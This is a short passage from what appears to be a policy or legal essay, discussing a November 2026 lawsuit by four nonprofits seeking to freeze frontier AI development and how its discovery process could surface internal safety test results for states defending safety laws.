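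The first real test of the evidence of catastrophic risk may come from a case that involves no state. In November 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and a fifth company to freeze the development of frontier AI (Nagle, 2026, *Nonprofits Sue Five Frontier AI Companies to Freeze Development*). The nonprofits will have to support their claims of danger, and a court may dismiss the suit before it hears any experts. If the suit survives, the nonprofits' lawyers could demand internal test results and question the people who produced them, as lawyers did in the social media injury cases. A state defending a safety law could then use what they find.
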